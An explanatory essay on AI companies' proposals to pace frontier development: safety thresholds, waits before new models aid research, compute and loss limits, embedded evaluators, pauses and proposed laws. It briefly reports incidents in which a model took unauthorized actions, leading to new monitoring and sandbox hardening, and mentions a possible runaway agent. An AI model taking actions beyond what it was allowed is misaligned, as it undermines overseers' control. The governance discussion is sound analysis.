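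In August, OpenAI slowed the release of its upcoming Astra model and paused some work after it couldn't rule out that the model had reached the critical level for hacking, Axios reports. OpenAI also said it was rewriting the document that defines that level. It had good reason to, since most of the text dated from 2023, when the dangers were theoretical. But when a company makes such a change just as a model reaches the limit, an outsider can't easily tell a sensible update from an excuse.

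Early in 2026, Anthropic had weakened a similar promise, to delay any model that could pose a catastrophic risk. Atlas Daily's *Anthropic Rewrites Safety Pledge, Says It Will Race Rivals*, citing Axios, reports that the new policy holds such a model back "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead". This follows the logic of the stag hunt, since a company that stops alone may only hand the lead to someone less careful. But it also weakens the promise when rivals are close, and Amodei says American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, so the promise may seldom apply.

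A threshold in law would be harder for a company to move. Politico obtained a confidential draft bill from Anthropic under which the government could block a model only if it threatened more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, according to TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026). The attack on Hugging Face did far less damage than that. A regulator that waited for losses of this size would act far too late, so it would have to estimate how much harm a model could do, and companies would dispute the estimate.

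### Making a new model wait

Amodei wants a delay of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a significantly more capable model is used to help build the next one. In a passage that Häggström quotes, Amodei adds that a qualified agency could make the delay much longer. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version, which still lets its staff use the new model for safety and security work, as Parekh (2026) explains in *AI*.

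A wait delays the next model by less than its own length, because researchers carry on with the older model in the meantime. Suppose the next model needs 120 days of research at the old pace, and the new model doubles that pace. Without a wait, the research takes 60 days. With a 14-day wait, the researchers do 14 days' worth with the old model and the other 106 days' worth in 53 days, which makes 67 days in all. The wait has gained a week. In general,

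delay = length of the wait × (1 − 1 ÷ speedup)

so a 90-day wait would gain 45 days in this example. If the new model made research only 20% faster than the old one did, a 14-day wait would gain about two days.

The formula gives a larger delay as self-improvement gets faster, which is when a delay is most needed. However good AI became at research, a chain of models, each helping to build the next, could grow by at most 26 models a year with a 14-day wait and four with a 90-day wait. Amodei's stated aim is to "prevent it from accelerating out of control", according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026).

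Without close inspection, companies could easily get round the rule. Someone would have to decide which models are capable enough to count, and a company could train five slightly better models instead of one much better one. Someone would also have to separate safety research from capabilities research, which is hard because some work is both, such as a method that makes a model follow instructions more reliably.

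### Limiting computing power, or the model itself

Inspectors can count chips much more easily than they can judge research. Johnson reports that Amodei is open to limiting the computing power that companies use for AI research and development, but is more "enthusiastic" about blocking companies from training or deploying new models until they have matching safeguards, because this rewards the company that makes its models safe soonest. A limit on chips gives careful and careless companies the same allowance. But blocking models requires someone to judge whether the safeguards are good enough, and a limit on chips avoids that problem.

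A limit on chips becomes weaker over time as algorithms improve. In November OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed limiting a model's pretraining loss instead. During pretraining, the first stage of training, a language model learns to predict the next word fragment in a huge amount of text, and its loss measures how badly it predicts. Researchers often express loss as perplexity, where a perplexity of 8 means that the model is, on average, as uncertain as someone choosing among eight equally likely fragments. Better algorithms and more chips both lower the loss, so a limit on loss covers both.

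*Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) describes how Pachocki's plan would work. Each company would adopt "common limits" based on loss and other measurements, and promise not to cross a limit until its ability to understand and monitor AI had reached a particular milestone. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, published Anthropic's own loss curve in reply, so Anthropic and Pachocki's company have now shown each other data that they usually keep secret.

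However, Kaplan doesn't think limiting loss is enough by itself. Loss doesn't depend on reinforcement learning, the later stage in which a model learns by trial and error to write code, solve problems and behave as an assistant. A company could therefore stop at the agreed loss and keep making its model more capable through reinforcement learning. OpenAI and Anthropic both traced part of the summer's misbehaviour to this stage, which a limit on loss wouldn't restrict.

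### Putting outsiders inside the company

Most of these limits work only if someone outside the company can check them. An embedded evaluator is an outside safety assessor with lasting access to an AI company, similar to an employee's. In his September essay, Amodei gave evaluators the job of confirming that a company keeps its safety commitments, reporting incidents, and examining both its finished models and how it trains them. Evaluators wouldn't slow development, but they could tell the public whether a company had completed a 14-day wait. Anthropic has since brought in METR, SecureBio and Accenture, according to Johnson.

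Amodei compares evaluators working inside AI companies to the supervisors who work inside banks. The media scholar Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, replies that banks accept supervisors because the government requires it and can impose heavy fines. Without that threat, he expects pay to undermine the evaluators' independence. He has seen Anthropic advertise entry-level jobs at around $400,000. He argues that an evaluator paid a fifth of that for similar work will eventually apply for one of those jobs, and that an evaluator who earns as much from Anthropic's own investors won't be independent. He compares such evaluators to Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that audited the energy company Enron before it collapsed in a fraud scandal.

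METR hasn't behaved like a captured auditor so far. Two weeks before Anthropic sold shares to the public, METR reported that AI was greatly speeding up the company's research. But Anthropic redacted much of METR's evidence, and Karpf quotes the writer SE Gyges as saying that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has over it. A law could deal with much of this by, for example, charging AI companies a fee, having an agency use the money to hire and assign evaluators, and barring evaluators from joining a company for several years after they inspect it.

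### From a petition to pauses

In early June Anthropic said the world would benefit from having "the option to slow or temporarily pause" AI development. It wanted a system that would let companies verify that their rivals had slowed down, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Anthropic urges industry coordination to allow for a 'pause' in AI development*. Reuters (2026) reports that Anthropic thought a meaningful pause would need several well-resourced companies, rules for starting and ending it, and someone to oversee it. Anthropic said a single company could pause more easily, but this would mostly change who was in the lead.

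OpenAI had taken a different position the day before, saying that democratic governments had to set the rules and that no one company or interest group should decide the pace. About a week later, Amodei also called for government intervention, writing that the release of frontier models that don't meet high safety standards should be "blocked or reversed", according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026).

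On July 28, a week after OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face, employees of the leading AI companies published a statement, "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the US government to back an international effort to build the "technical and governance tools needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI* lists Amodei and his co-founders Jared Kaplan and Jack Clark among the signatories, along with Pachocki of OpenAI, Meta's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao, and Anca Dragan, who leads AI safety at Google DeepMind. Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the statement as companies. A day later, it had more than 1,200 signatures.

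The signatories wanted governments to make a slowdown possible in case AI research by AI became too fast to control, but they didn't ask anyone to slow down yet. Steven Sinofsky, a former Microsoft executive, criticized them, writing, "It is their company. They could just stop." That is a reasonable criticism of a chief executive but unfair to the engineers who signed. Meta was also divided. Its chief scientist signed on the same day that Mark Zuckerberg attacked rival companies for being "overwhelmingly filled with doom".

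Within weeks, OpenAI and Anthropic showed they could stop some of their work. In August OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks. A few days earlier, Anthropic had said it wouldn't need to pause as long as it followed the safeguards in its 186-page report. At the start of September, Anthropic disclosed that it had paused some training of unreleased models for several weeks after the July incidents. It told Axios that it had used the time to install real-time monitoring and strengthen its sandboxes (*Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions*, 2026).

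These pauses had a definite purpose, which counts in their favor. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, argued that pacing means taking however long it takes to meet a reasonable safety standard. But each company chose what to pause, when and for how long, and outsiders couldn't have checked a pause that Anthropic hadn't told them about. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Nolan that the industry needs "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier, not just ad hoc decisions to slow down".

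### Amodei's three steps

Amodei published his plan on September 12. Its three steps involve more and more people:

- Each frontier company gives embedded evaluators lasting access. Anthropic committed itself to this without waiting for others.
- Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked AI progress, with help from their governments.
- Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, above all China, and take seriously the difficulty of checking that everyone complies.

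An agreement between companies needs government help partly because of competition law. Rivals who agree to hold back their products can look like a cartel, even if their motive is safety. *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Amodei wants the US government to grant a waiver.

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised the same day to match the commitment on evaluators. Three days later he said that OpenAI would slow down without waiting for Congress, and stressed that pacing doesn't mean stopping (Constantin, *Sam Altman*, 2026). He accepted that putting more effort into safety would have a downside, but thought it worthwhile to keep people confident that American companies were developing AI responsibly (Bloomberg, *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Voices Support for ‘Pacing’ AI Development*, 2026). In June OpenAI had said that no single company should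 decide the pace, but by September it was ready to slow down before any government required it to.

Governments have done less about the other two steps. Amodei says the White House Accord on Super Intelligence advocated industry-wide measures similar to embedded evaluators, but at the end of November he was still asking for a law to require them. He also welcomed White House steps to set up the hotline with China for AI incidents, which could stop one government from mistaking a runaway agent for a deliberate attack.

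### The November proposals

On November 30 Amodei set out five principles for a federal law that would apply only to companies at or near the frontier. The table, based on summaries by Parekh and Johnson, compares each principle with what Anthropic says it is already doing.

| Principle | What the law would require | What Anthropic does now |
|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | An assessment whenever a company starts training a frontier model or using it internally, and disclosure of serious incidents | Publishes reports on the risks of its models |
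| Testing and auditing | Tests by the government or licensed outsiders, who could block a release or internal training | Lets METR assess its models and safety practices |
| Embedded evaluators | Employee-like access for outsiders at every frontier company | Has evaluators from three organisations |
| A speed limit on self-improvement | A wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days at first | Waits 14 days |
| Pacing the frontier | No training or deployment past certain levels of capability without matching safety and security | Has delayed its next model and paused general releases of new frontier models |

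The biggest change from most existing rules is that the law would cover models before release, so it could have applied to OpenAI's unreleased prototype. Amodei suggests that Congress could let a federal body, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, decide when a pause is warranted. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that Amodei wants federal law to be "a floor rather than a ceiling", so that states could be stricter. Amodei also says that obeying the law shouldn't protect a company from being sued for harm it causes through carelessness.

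Anthropic has delayed pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Amodei says no incident prompted the delay, and that Anthropic will extend it if safety and security haven't improved enough by January. The company wants the time to make the model harder to steal and to improve its alignment. It had already moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work. *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026) reports that more than 100 others are now joining them, including several of the company's most senior research leaders. Anthropic also says it has found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its own systems.

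These are real costs, but they aren't binding. Parekh notes that Amodei calls the voluntary steps experiments, not permanent commitments.

### Are the steps far too small?

*Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" because the leading American companies are so close together and usually lead Chinese ones by no more than six to 12 months. Six weeks is half of a three-month lead. It matters much less to everyone else, because if the length of tasks that agents can finish doubles every 3.6 months, six weeks of progress makes those tasks only about 30% longer. Delaying one company's pretraining also doesn't stop its rivals, or its own work on improving its existing models.

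Häggström makes the same complaint about the 14-day wait. His figure of 84 days gained over six generations of models is generous to Anthropic, because the formula above would give only 42 days if each new model doubled the pace of research and the old one kept working during each wait.

The Straits Times reports that Amodei answered that even a limited delay stops a new model from starting work on its successor immediately, and that Anthropic may lengthen the wait. The trial might also show whether the rule is workable, for example whether staff can tell safety research from capabilities research. That seems to be the best argument for 14 days, but it supports a trial with one or two models and is a poor reason to keep the wait at 14 days afterwards.

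Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, is more concerned about the strategy behind the steps. Amodei says Anthropic is in a "race to the top", in which its good practices spread to other companies. He says he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which safety practice made them choose Anthropic, and that those companies then become much more interested in it. Mowshowitz likes this, and he agrees with Amodei that states should be free to go further and that companies should remain liable. But he thinks a company that races to build superintelligence in order to set an example also makes its rivals race. He thinks the example doesn't justify this, because the safety standards Anthropic presents as the top are "still woefully inadequate".

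Events since September support both of them. Within a day, OpenAI promised to match Anthropic's commitment on evaluators, as Amodei's theory predicts. But according to Constantin, Google DeepMind credited self-improvement for a leap in its Gemini model the day before Anthropic announced its delay. One company's restraint had evidently not made others embarrassed about self-improvement.

Other critics have given up on Anthropic's approach. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* that more than 100 people protested outside the company's headquarters on the day its shares began trading and called for a ban on recursive self-improvement. A few days earlier, a coalition organised by the Center for AI Safety declared that Anthropic was not a safe AI lab. Amodei still considers a halt infeasible.

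The company's shares closed almost 16% higher on the day it announced the delay. One day's trading proves little, and investors may have expected worse news, but the rise weakens the excuse that they won't tolerate any delay.

### Who should set the pace?

Karpf objects to letting AI companies decide, so even a much longer delay wouldn't satisfy him. He believes Amodei is sincere but points out that each of Amodei's proposals would help Anthropic and that the company can revise them when they get in its way. He would prefer the government to use the powers it has. He cites Lina Khan, a former head of the Federal Trade Commission, who thinks the agency could do far more to hold AI companies responsible for harm.

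The year's events give him a good case. Anthropic weakened its promise to hold back dangerous models, and OpenAI began rewriting its definition of "critical" risk when it couldn't rule out that a model had reached that level. Both companies may have had sound reasons, but a safety rule doesn't protect other people much if the company can change it when it no longer agrees with it.

Karpf is less convincing when he says that Amodei wants the industry to regulate itself. In September, Amodei had asked governments to make evaluators compulsory, and in November he proposed that government or licensed testers be able to block a company's training runs. The two men disagree more about who should write the rules. If Anthropic drafts them, it may choose requirements that it already meets and its competitors don't. Amodei answers that Anthropic tries "very hard" to make proposals that slow down frontier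 companies and help smaller ones, according to Fortune's *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a DMV for AI* (2026). Many of the rules it has supported exempt companies with low revenue or low spending on training. This is a fair answer to the charge that Anthropic wants to crush start-ups, but it doesn't address the possibility that Anthropic would gain an advantage over OpenAI or Google.

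Some opponents want a court to decide instead. On November 12, nonprofits including Public Citizen sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco to block further development of the most advanced models, as Claims Journal reported that month. They rely on California's laws against unfair business practices and cite company leaders' own warnings that AI could threaten humanity. A victory would stop several American companies at once but wouldn't bind Chinese developers. The case might also discourage executives from giving such warnings publicly.
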